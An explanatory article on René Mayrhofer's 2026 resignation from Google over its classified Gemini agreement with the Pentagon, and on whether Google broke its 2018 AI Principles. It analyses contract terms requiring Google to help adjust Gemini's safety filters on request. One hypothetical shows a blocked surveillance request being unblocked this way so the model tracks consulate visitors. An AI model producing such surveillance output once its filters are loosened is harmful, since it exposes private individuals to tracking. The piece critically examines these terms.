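# René Mayrhofer's resignation from Google over its classified AI agreement with the Pentagon

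## Who is René Mayrhofer, and how did he resign?

René Mayrhofer is an Austrian computer scientist who resigned from Google in May 2026 over the company's work for the US military. He is a tenured professor of computer security at Johannes Kepler University Linz, where he heads the Institute of Networks and Security. From 2017 he also worked for Google on Android security. In late April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini AI models for classified work. Three weeks later Mayrhofer wrote a farewell letter to his colleagues, saying the agreement left him no choice but to leave. The letter became public in June, and reporters in several countries wrote about it.

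In *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell*, the published text of the letter, Mayrhofer (2026) makes five charges against Google's management. He quotes the 2018 AI Principles, in which Google ruled out certain uses of AI for weapons and surveillance, and contrasts them with what the company does now, implying that it broke a promise. He holds that the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War and he calls the "Ministry of War", has already violated international law while claiming a "lawful purpose". He fears that the US government will use Google's AI against Europeans, himself included. He complains that top management decided all this without debating it with staff or telling them. He also accuses management of quietly giving up its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because AI models use so much energy.

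Of Mayrhofer's five complaints, only the one about secrecy is based on what he saw inside Google. The other four concern published policies, the US government's conduct and a contract he had no part in, so whether they are right depends on other evidence.

### Career and work on Android

Mayrhofer earned his master's degree and doctorate in Linz. According to his speaker page at the European Forum Alpbach, an Austrian conference, he was a researcher in Linz from 2002 to 2005, then a research fellow at Lancaster University in England, a professor at the University of Vienna and, for about a year, head of research and development at the company eSYS. In 2010 he became a professor at the university of applied sciences in Hagenberg, where he led a research centre for mobile security. One result of the centre's work was a prototype of an Austrian driving licence on a smartphone, according to Google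 Research's profile of him, *Rene Mayrhofer*.

He had studied Android's security from the outside since 2009. He recalls in the letter that anyone could read the source code, but outside researchers found it very hard to reach the people who wrote it, let alone discuss new defences with them. When Google offered him the job of director of Android Platform Security in 2017, he found it impossible to refuse, although he and his family had qualms because Donald Trump was president. He moved to Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters. He took leave from Linz but kept supervising master's and doctoral students there, according to his biography at USENIX, an association of computing researchers.

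Android had just passed two billion users. The platform security team protects them against attackers such as thieves with the phone in hand, makers of malicious apps, and people at the many firms that supply a phone's chips and software. Mayrhofer is particularly proud of two changes. With Android 10, encryption of the whole device became the default even on the cheapest models, so a thief cannot read the stored data without the owner's key. The team also introduced end-to-end encrypted backup, in which the phone encrypts the data before sending it to Google, which has no key to read it. He writes that Google did this quietly while the public argument about encryption was about Apple.

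Another project he lists, insider attack resistance, reveals more about his thinking. A phone has a tamper-resistant chip that checks the owner's PIN or password and guards the keys to the data. In principle, someone at Google or the phone's manufacturer could extract those keys by sending out an update with altered software for the chip. Since Android Pie, the version before Android 10, the design has blocked such an update unless the owner cooperates. According to Google Research, even Google and the manufacturer cannot get round this. Mayrhofer writes in the letter that the team made users safer even against "a potentially malicious sub-part of Google itself".

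So he had spent years treating his employer as a possible threat to its own users, and it seems fair to read the letter with that habit in mind. That experience does not make him an expert on military contracts, and he writes that he was never really involved with Google's cloud business, which sells computing power and AI models to large customers.

In 2018 Mayrhofer signed the open letter in which employees objected to Google's work for the Pentagon, and Google then chose not to renew the contract. He counts this among the things that made the company attractive. He also recalls that the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still took difficult questions from staff every week, and that Google expected employees to bring their own values to work. He gave this fond account while explaining why he was leaving, so it is better evidence of what he felt he had lost than of how Google made decisions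 in 2017.

### Was he a director?

Most headlines about the resignation in June 2026 called Mayrhofer a Google "director," and some called him the head of Android security, but both titles were years out of date.

Mayrhofer stayed in Mountain View for less than two years. In July 2019, he announced on Twitter (as rene_mobile) that he and his family were moving back to Austria and that the university would again be his main job. He said he would stay involved with Android security to work on its medium- and long-term strategy. The organisers of the Linux Security Summit Europe (2024) introduced him as a former director who was still involved in Android security. Google Research also describes him as a former leader of the team and his later role as advisory.

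Reports differ slightly on his final title. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) says he moved from director to a principal engineering and architecture role, while TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships* calls him a principal software engineer. A principal engineer is a senior technical specialist who need not manage anyone. In a social media post about his departure, preserved in a copy on the website Elektrine, Mayrhofer describes his work for Google since returning to Austria as part-time. *Only choice to resign* (2026), an unattributed news article, says he had once been in the management chain but no longer was.

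The mistake is understandable, since he opens the letter with the director's job Google offered him in 2017, but it distorts the story. Google lost a respected adviser with years of experience at the company, and somebody else was already running Android security. A part-time engineer in Linz would also hear less about a cloud contract than a serving director in California, which matters for his complaint that nobody told him about it.

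### From the agreement to the letter

Google and the Pentagon signed the agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April 2026, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Google spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had amended its existing Pentagon contract. Google researchers protested against the agreement while the two sides were still negotiating, and hundreds of employees signed an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse it.

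Mayrhofer dated his letter 18 May, exactly three weeks after the signing. He wrote that the decision had been incredibly hard because of the people he would miss, but also easy because it had become "unavoidable". He described himself as a pacifist who had decided long ago not to work for armed forces that wage offensive war. He thanked Dave Kleidermacher and Nick Kralevich, two senior figures in Android security, for trusting him with the job in 2017. He directed his anger at top management and wrote warmly about almost everyone else.

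Colleagues read the letter before Mayrhofer posted it on his own website. The page lists 7 June as its last update, and *Only choice to resign* treats that as the day he posted it, though he may have done so a little earlier. Few people noticed until Business Insider obtained the internal version and reported on it around 11 June. TechSpot, eWeek and others followed on 12 June. By 13 June the story had reached the Swedish business press, where Stenlund (2026), in *Google-chef lämnar i protest*, presented the resignation as the latest internal protest against Google's changed attitude to military AI. Mayrhofer later wrote on his blog that the letter had travelled much further than he expected (Telecom Live, *Google’s Android security head resigns*).

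### The two versions

Reporters' quotations differ slightly because they worked from two texts, Mayrhofer's internal letter and the version on his website. The internal letter was titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass", and on his website he added "Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell" before this title. In the internal version, management has abandoned "the goals" to become carbon-neutral, and "the current Google management" signs deals with the military. The published version has "its goals" instead of "the goals" and omits "current". Business Today (2026) quotes the internal version, and Collins quotes it in part in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, an article for the technology site TechRadar.

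Neither change alters an accusation. Dropping "current" makes the criticism sound slightly less personal to the people now in charge, but the sentence still describes management as "now" signing such deals, so the meaning is almost the same.

Mayrhofer's own text is a safer guide to what he claimed than the reporting, some of which differs from his letter more than the letter's two versions differ from each other. Mayrhofer wrote that proactively harming people was not something he could or would be involved with. TechSpot added "Google's willingness to" before that sentence and changed "harming" to "harm", which turns a statement about his own limits into an accusation that Google is willing to harm people. Business Today also describes Andreas Kirsch, a researcher at the company's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, as leaving for similar reasons, but eWeek and Stenlund report only that Kirsch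 criticised the agreement in public.

### What he told Business Insider, and Google's response

Mayrhofer confirmed to Business Insider that the letter was genuine. According to TechSpot, he added that Google still had "very good" people, but that they had less and less influence on the company's direction. He also said that, unlike many of his colleagues, he did not depend on Google for his living.

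The last remark is candid, and it limits what one can infer from the resignation. Mayrhofer gave up a part-time job and kept a tenured professorship. An employee with a mortgage in California and a visa that depends on the employer would risk far more by resigning, so staying doesn't show that they think the agreement is right. Mayrhofer's secure position doesn't count against him either. It left him freer than most to say what he thought, and it has no bearing on whether the charges in the letter are true.

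Google had not commented on the resignation or the blog post when *Only choice to resign* was published. The article quotes a statement Google gave to Business Insider, in which the company opposes the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The statement describes general policy and does not respond to Mayrhofer. Because it covers only *domestic* surveillance, it would offer little reassurance to people outside the United States, such as Mayrhofer, a professor in Austria.

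### Notice period and later work

Mayrhofer's contract required three months' notice, so he formally remained a Google employee until 31 August 2026. He planned to spend the time finishing his projects or handing them to others, but announced that he would immediately stop any work on AI systems that the agreement might cover. It is unclear how much of this work he had. He specialized in phone security and had kept away from the cloud business, so it may not have been much. Stopping was still consistent with his reasons for leaving, since three more months of such work would have meant contributing to what he objected to.

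After leaving Google, Mayrhofer planned to work on much the same subjects as before: encrypted communication and storage, digital identity that protects privacy, operating system security, and supply-chain security, which is the problem of trusting software and hardware that passes through many parties. In the post on Elektrine, he said he would continue this research from a purely academic position and invited people who work on Android to get in touch about collaborating.

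Mayrhofer told his followers that he would no longer be a contact between outside researchers and Google's internal teams. He had filled that role for years, and had badly missed having such a contact himself before 2017. Johannes Kepler University Linz lists him as head of his institute, but there is much less documentation of what he has done since 31 August than of what he planned to do.

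## What does Google's agreement with the Pentagon allow?

The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. It contains reservations about mass surveillance inside the United States and about autonomous weapons, but legal experts doubt that these bind the Pentagon. Google has no right to veto lawful operations and must help adjust Gemini's safety filters when the government asks. Neither side has published the contract, so outsiders know its wording only from a few clauses that journalists have quoted.

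### Gemini at the Pentagon before the agreement

Google was already a large supplier to the Pentagon. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion cloud computing contract, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Three years later the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI, with Gemini as the chatbot. In March 2026 Google added AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. The Pentagon's workforce of about three million could use them, but only on unclassified systems. The contract that Google and the Pentagon amended in April was worth $200 million, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026).

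The technology for classified work was ready before the agreement. In May 2025 Google Cloud announced that the Pentagon had authorized a version of Google's cloud for secret data, which can run "air-gapped", with no connection to the public internet. Customers could use Gemini on this version and at the top-secret level, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google and the Pentagon still had to settle what the Pentagon could use the technology for.

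### The demand for "any lawful use"

AI companies usually sell their models with a usage policy, a list of things the customer promises not to do with them. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Under this provision, only the law, and not the company's policy, limits what the Pentagon may do with a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the memorandum and the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

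US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage war without human control, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic was therefore willing to do a lot of work that Mayrhofer, a pacifist, would have refused.

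At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary could sabotage or spy on military systems. He also mentioned a law that would instead compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions because it was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

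OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon that day. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI also made a deal, and that both companies accepted the lawful-use standard. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, and its deal caused an outcry. In response, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic," and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

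When Google signed two months later, it knew the consequences a competitor had faced for refusing. That makes its decision easier to understand but doesn't change what the terms permit.

### Where Anthropic's court cases stand

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded in that case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model. Lin struck down the designation under the first law and granted a permanent injunction, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

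In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the second law, because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. It upheld the designation on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One of the three judges dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* on 20 November that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed several earlier panel rulings that favoured the executive.

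At the start of December 2026, one of Anthropic's designations had thus been struck down and the other was still in force. The risk of refusing is still hard to judge for a company in Google's position. The Pentagon can buy from another supplier, but whether it can also blacklist the one that refused may depend on which law it uses.

### "Any lawful government purpose"

The technology news site The Information first reported the terms of Google's agreement, citing a person familiar with it. A source also confirmed the lawful-use standard to Axios, which reported it in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

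The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", rather than for a list of approved uses. Nothing in the quoted clauses requires an office to tell Google what it is using Gemini for. The permission covers both drafting a supply order and selecting targets for an air strike, provided that each is lawful. In practice, the government's own lawyers will usually decide whether a use is lawful.

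The phrase excludes unlawful uses, so Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* overstates the access by calling it "unrestricted". But the Pentagon has to obey the law whatever its contracts contain, so the phrase adds little protection compared with having no clause about use.

### Why lawyers read "should not" as non-binding

The agreement mentions the two uses that Anthropic wanted to ban. In one sentence, the parties agree that Gemini is "not intended for" mass surveillance inside the United States and "should not" serve that purpose. The same sentence covers autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, and ends with a qualification: "without appropriate human oversight and control".

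Contracts that create a duty normally say that a party "shall" or "must" do something, or "may not" do it. "Should" usually expresses a recommendation, and "not intended for" describes the product's purpose without committing the buyer to anything. If a Pentagon office used Gemini for mass surveillance anyway, Google would have trouble pointing to a promise that the Pentagon had broken, and without one it could hardly sue or cancel the contract on that ground. The legal experts whom Nolan cites conclude that the clause puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

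The rest of the sentence weakens it further. According to The Next Web, the agreement does not define "appropriate human oversight and control". This could mean an officer studying each target for an hour or approving a list of fifty with a single click. It is also unclear whether the phrase applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, the clause does not even advise against domestic mass surveillance, as long as a human supervises it appropriately.

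Firmer wording would probably have made some difference, even though Google cannot watch what happens on a classified network. Anthropic faced a similar limit. Its two bans were purely contractual, and it could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor stop a forbidden use by technical means, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. Yet the Pentagon spent months trying to get rid of those bans, which it would hardly have done if it thought they had no effect on its own staff. Government lawyers read contracts before they approve a project, and "may not" gives them a reason to refuse that "should not" lacks.

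The clause may still have some effect. A cautious official could follow it, and a judge might use it to interpret other parts of the contract. The unpublished text could also contain a definition or remedy that strengthens it, although Google has not cited one.

### No veto over operations

Schoon reports in *Google’s updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for ‘any lawful government purpose’* that the agreement gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". For example, Google could not veto a commander's lawful decision to use Gemini in planning an attack.

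This clause appears to address a complaint the Pentagon made in its dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

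Michael's worry about the military having to call a software company in the middle of a battle is reasonable, but a ban on two kinds of use, agreed in advance, would require a call only if the military wanted to break it. Google could have accepted the veto clause and still asked for "may not" in the clause on surveillance and weapons. That wording, unlike a veto, would have made clear to the Pentagon beforehand which uses were off limits.

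### Safety filters, and a request they would block

Google must also "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters" whenever the government asks. To protect their models, companies train them to refuse some requests and run separate software that screens what users type and what the models answer. The software is easier to change because nobody has to retrain the model.

There are good reasons for such a clause. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency to make the model suitable for its work. Epidemiologists have to ask about dangerous germs, and a filter designed for the general public can't easily distinguish an epidemiologist from someone planning an attack. Soldiers who defend against chemical weapons would have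 the same problem with Gemini.

The clause applies equally to less innocent requests. An invented example shows how the four terms work together. An intelligence analyst has a file of mobile phone locations that the government bought from a data broker. The analyst asks Gemini to find everyone who visited a certain foreign consulate in Chicago over the past year and work out where each of them lives. A filter flags this as tracking private individuals and blocks it.

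For an ordinary customer, the matter would probably end there, but the Pentagon can ask Google to adjust the filter. Its lawyers would argue that the purpose is lawful because, as legal experts told Nolan, US authorities may buy commercially available data and analyse it with AI. Google could reply that this looks like domestic mass surveillance, which the system "should not" be used for. The Pentagon might answer that it is counter-intelligence, that an analyst checks every name, or that the clause is not binding. Google has no veto, so it would have to help adjust the filter, and Gemini would produce the list when the analyst sent the request again.

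Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research organization LawAI, reads the agreement similarly. He told Nolan that if a technical safeguard stops the government from doing something lawful, Google must remove it. His reading is slightly stronger than the quoted phrase "assist in adjusting", which could leave room to argue about how far an adjustment must go. It is also unclear whether Google would have to retrain Gemini if the refusal came from the model itself rather than a filter.

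### Comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI accepted the same general standard as Google but seems to have kept more control. OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, Axios reports, whereas Google agreed to adjust its own on request. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance but found none in Google's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

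| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic, before the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| General standard | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful uses | Uses that its policy for the Pentagon allowed |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | "Should not", with no binding promise according to legal experts | A guarantee against some kinds, in Bullock's reading | Banned |
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not" without appropriate human oversight | A limit OpenAI says it shares with Google; how firmly the contract secures it is uncertain | Lethal autonomous warfare banned |
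| Safety filters | Google helps adjust them on request | OpenAI says it keeps full discretion | The Pentagon's version of Claude had monitoring that could not block requests |

The table leaves out xAI, which accepted the lawful-use standard but whose other terms have received much less attention.

Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that other passages could undermine the guarantee he saw. The same caution applies to Google, where outsiders have even less official text to go on. Google's terms are the most permissive of the three as far as anyone outside can tell, and "strictly weaker" is subject to the same qualification.

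Anthropic had the strictest contract, but the last row of the table shows that the special version of Claude it supplied for national security work ran without software that could block a request. It recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic relied on the model's training and on two firm prohibitions. Google also relies on training, but the wording of its contract is weaker and it has promised to help loosen its filters. A military user who wanted to do something that both companies consider wrong would at least have to break a contract to do it with Claude.

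### How Google and the Pentagon defend the terms

Google said in its public statement that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of technology companies that support national security. It called its position on surveillance and weapons, which it also gave to Business Insider, a "private and public sector consensus".

The Pentagon claims to share this view. Its spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That makes its treatment of Anthropic harder to explain. If the Pentagon doesn't want to do these things, a contract that forbids them should barely constrain it, at least where the two sides agree on what the words mean.

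Supporters of the Pentagon answer that the principle matters even if the forbidden uses never arise. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Another argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Google. This is a strong reason to deny companies a say in individual operations, but a weaker reason to reject every fixed limit, because the government can negotiate the limits, refuse them or buy from someone else.

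According to EconoTimes, Google told the BBC in October that it reviews public-sector contracts against its usage policies and AI Principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. In February, after one such ethics review, it withdrew from a Pentagon contest to develop software for drone swarms. A review works best when Google knows what the customer wants to build. Under this agreement, Google gave the Pentagon general permission, and the Pentagon can choose the uses later without telling Google.

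On 1 May 2026, four days after Google signed its agreement, the Pentagon announced agreements for AI on classified networks with eight companies: Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Anthropic was not on the list. The Pentagon described the planned work as support for lawful operations. A few days earlier, Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, had told CNBC that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing", as quoted in Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026).

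If Google alone had refused, the Pentagon would still have had advanced AI on classified networks, because it has so many other suppliers. A refusal would have kept Gemini off those networks under these terms, and it might have made it harder for the Pentagon to present lawful use as the industry's normal standard.

### What the Pentagon does with Gemini on classified networks

Very little about this is public, even in December 2026. The Pentagon has access to Gemini through an API, which lets its own programs send requests to the model and receive answers. The Next Web reports that Google is not building a special military model under the agreement, and that classified networks are used for mission planning, intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Gemini could help with any of these because the Pentagon has installed it on those networks, but its presence there is not evidence that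 it was used in a particular operation.

Stanley said in April that Gemini was saving military staff "thousands of man hours on a weekly basis", but he said it around the time of the signing, so he was probably describing mostly unclassified office work. The US military has also confirmed in general terms that it used advanced AI tools in the war with Iran, with humans making the final decisions, but this does not establish that Gemini was one of them.

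Gemini is also probably not steering weapons itself at present. A Google DeepMind researcher who opposes the agreement told Nolan that current models of this type are too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. The researcher was more worried that companies would get used to handing over general-purpose AI with few conditions, and then find it hard to tighten the terms when more capable models arrive.

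Google may not know much more than the public about how the Pentagon uses Gemini, because it cannot see the Pentagon's requests or Gemini's answers on an air-gapped network. Its managers know what they agreed to, but they cannot tell whether anyone has followed the advice about surveillance and weapons unless the Pentagon tells them.

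## Did Google break its 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance?

Google did not break its promise by signing the agreement, because it had already withdrawn the promise. In June 2018 it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including some weapons and some kinds of surveillance. It removed the list in February 2025 and signed the agreement in April 2026. Mayrhofer is right that Google's position has changed a great deal, although the list allowed more military work than people tend to think. A separate pledge against autonomous weapons, which Google DeepMind signed in July 2018, is harder to dismiss because the laboratory does not seem to have withdrawn it.

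### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon had millions of hours of drone video and too few analysts to watch it. Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven to have software watch some of it. His memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), gave the team the first task of building algorithms to detect and classify objects in drone footage and alert analysts, as part of the campaign against the Islamic State. The department began with 38 classes of objects.

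Google won its part of the work in September 2017 through a contractor in Virginia, and the press revealed it the following March. Executives played it down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) found that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. The contract was also part of a wider push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

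Google said the technology was for "non-offensive uses only", and Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told staff it would not fly drones or launch weapons. In an open letter that Mayrhofer signed, employees replied that once the military had the software, it could easily use the software for these tasks. The letter, reproduced in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed and a dozen resigned.

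Google let the Maven contract run until it expired, though Mayrhofer's farewell letter describes this as a cancellation. On 1 June 2018, Greene told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" and that the 18-month contract would end in March 2019, as BuzzFeed News' *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project* reported. In a blog post a few days later, Google rejected calls to cancel the contract and wrote that its cloud division "honors its contracts". According to The Intercept, Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

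Google still made a real concession by giving up the expected growth, and the protesters had good reason to think they had won. But Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, and Maven has since become a $13 billion programme, Tom's Hardware reports.

### What Google ruled out in 2018

On 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI Principles. It called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. After seven general objectives came a list of four areas in which it would not design or deploy AI:

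- Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
- Weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to injure them.
- Surveillance technologies that gather or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms".
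- Anything "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Just below the list, Google wrote that it was not developing AI for use in weapons but would continue to work with governments and the military "in many other areas". Its examples were cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. A Pentagon contract therefore did not in itself break the promise. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) wrongly describes the list as having "prohibited military use", though many people remember it that way.

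The employees had asked for a policy containing the word "ever". Google left that word out and said at the start of its principles that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned. Kelleher (2018) was sceptical on the day the principles appeared, in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai had not said how Google would be accountable for keeping to them.

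In a blog post for customers the same day, Google's cloud division said that Google would "not support the use of AI for weaponized systems", with no qualification about principal purpose. The post added that Google could not control all downstream uses of its technology. Anyone who read only that post could reasonably have believed that Google had promised more than the list contained.

### Would the agreement have broken the list?

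If the list had still been in force when Google signed on 27 April 2026, the weapons clause would probably not have stopped it from selling Gemini to the Pentagon. People use Gemini to draft emails, write code and summarise documents, so its principal purpose is not to injure anyone. Google had anticipated this distinction in 2018, when it said that in judging a use it would consider, among other factors, whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or developing custom solutions.

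But the clause also contains the words "or implementation". If the Pentagon connected Gemini to a program that ranks targets for air strikes, the model would still be general-purpose, but that implementation would directly facilitate injury. Google's own role would weaken the defense that the Pentagon had built the program. Google had promised not to "deploy" AI in this area, and under the agreement it supplies the model for classified networks and must help adjust the safety filters on request. To keep to the 2018 list, Google would at least have had to exclude such uses from the contract. The agreement instead does not prohibit lawful targeting and only advises against doing it without appropriate human oversight.

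In a less famous sentence of the 2018 text, Google also promised to "limit potentially harmful or abusive applications" of technologies with many uses. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist quoted in Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018), asked that June what responsibility developers keep for such technologies after releasing them. Google's position then was that it kept some. It has since given up most of its means of exercising that responsibility with the Pentagon, by accepting that it has no veto and by helping to change the filters.

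The surveillance clause banned only surveillance that violates international norms. Police tap phones with a judge's permission and states spy on one another, and few governments would say that either practice always violates those norms. Google did not specify which norms it meant, so a breach is difficult to prove.

But this clause was stricter than the clauses around it in two ways. It applied to any technology that *uses* information for improper surveillance, whatever the technology's main purpose, so Google could not have defended itself by calling Gemini general-purpose. It also protected people everywhere, whereas the agreement's non-binding reservation covers only surveillance inside the United States. If the Pentagon used Gemini to build profiles of a whole foreign population, Google would have struggled to reconcile that with its 2018 list. The agreement does not even advise against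 such profiling if it is lawful. Nobody outside the government knows whether anything like this has happened.

Google's 2018 clause on international law ruled out technologies whose *purpose* contravenes that law, and neither Gemini's purpose nor the stated purpose of the agreement does. Mayrhofer accuses the Pentagon of having already violated international law. Such a record would be a reason to expect misuse, but it wouldn't make misuse the purpose of the technology. His worry fits most naturally under the clause on overall harm, which required Google to weigh the risk of misuse against the benefits and so left it more discretion than the other clauses did.

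### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, announced new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. Their reasons were that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology with billions of users, that governments and standards bodies had meanwhile published their own frameworks, and that there was a global competition for leadership in AI. They wanted democracies to lead, and companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "supports national security".

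They replaced the old text with three principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Their post did not mention that they had removed the list of excluded applications.

Under the revised principles, Google would still weigh benefits against risks and consider whether a customer wanted custom work or a widely available product. It also kept a commitment to international law. *Our AI Principles*, the revised text, commits the company to using human oversight and "due diligence" to keep its work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In its February report on responsible AI, two months before it signed the agreement, Google (2026) confirmed that the revised principles still guided its work.

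Mayrhofer would have had a stronger case if he had held Google to this newer text. Google could have investigated its customer before signing, even though it cannot monitor the classified networks now. It is unknown whether Google asked the Pentagon for any assurances about international law. If it did not, it is hard to see what due diligence it did.

The reasons Manyika and Hassabis gave for the revision also don't justify deleting the list. AI has become a general-purpose technology, as they said, but the 2018 principles already treated general-purpose tools separately. Google could also have helped defend democracies against cyberattacks without deleting the list, since it had named cybersecurity as permitted work in 2018. The list ruled out only some kinds of national security work, and Manyika and Hassabis did not explain which of those Google now wanted to do.

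### Withdrawing a promise before acting

The agreement cannot have broken Google's 2018 list of commitments on weapons and surveillance, because Google had already withdrawn the list. It did so publicly, and journalists noticed within days. People may be angry that Google dropped the commitments and then signed the agreement, but Google did not deceive them about its policy.

Any breach of the list would have to have occurred between June 2018 and February 2025. In 2024, TIME revealed that Google was selling services to Israel's military (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). Whether those sales violated the list depends on what the military used the services for, and has no direct bearing on the contract that made Mayrhofer resign.

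Withdrawing a promise can be wrong too. Google made this one while its employees were protesting, days after it gave way on Maven, and some of them probably stayed, or others joined, because of it. A rule against weapons work is most useful when a powerful customer wants that work, so a company that drops the rule as demand grows has given its staff a weaker commitment than they thought.

In Google's favour, the 2018 document was a company policy that explicitly allowed for future changes, and no management can bind its successors forever with a blog post. It seems fair to conclude that Google was entitled to change the policy but should have told its employees more frankly what it was removing and why. Google abandoned its promise but, at least as far as the list is concerned, did not break it.

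### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

Hassabis has never accepted even the milder description. Shortly after the revision, he told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed". When Perrigo asked him in April 2025 whether he had compromised, he replied that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental thing had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

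In his view, the world had become more dangerous, and one could no longer take for granted that democratic values would prevail. Capable AI models had also become freely available, so anyone could use them for anything. He distinguished this commodity technology from custom work, which he wanted Google to do in fields such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he saw a moral duty to help.

Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over the agreement, rejects this defence. He sees a principle as a commitment people make in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later, when the benefits seem large. By that standard, a company that promises only to weigh each case as it comes has made no commitment it could break.

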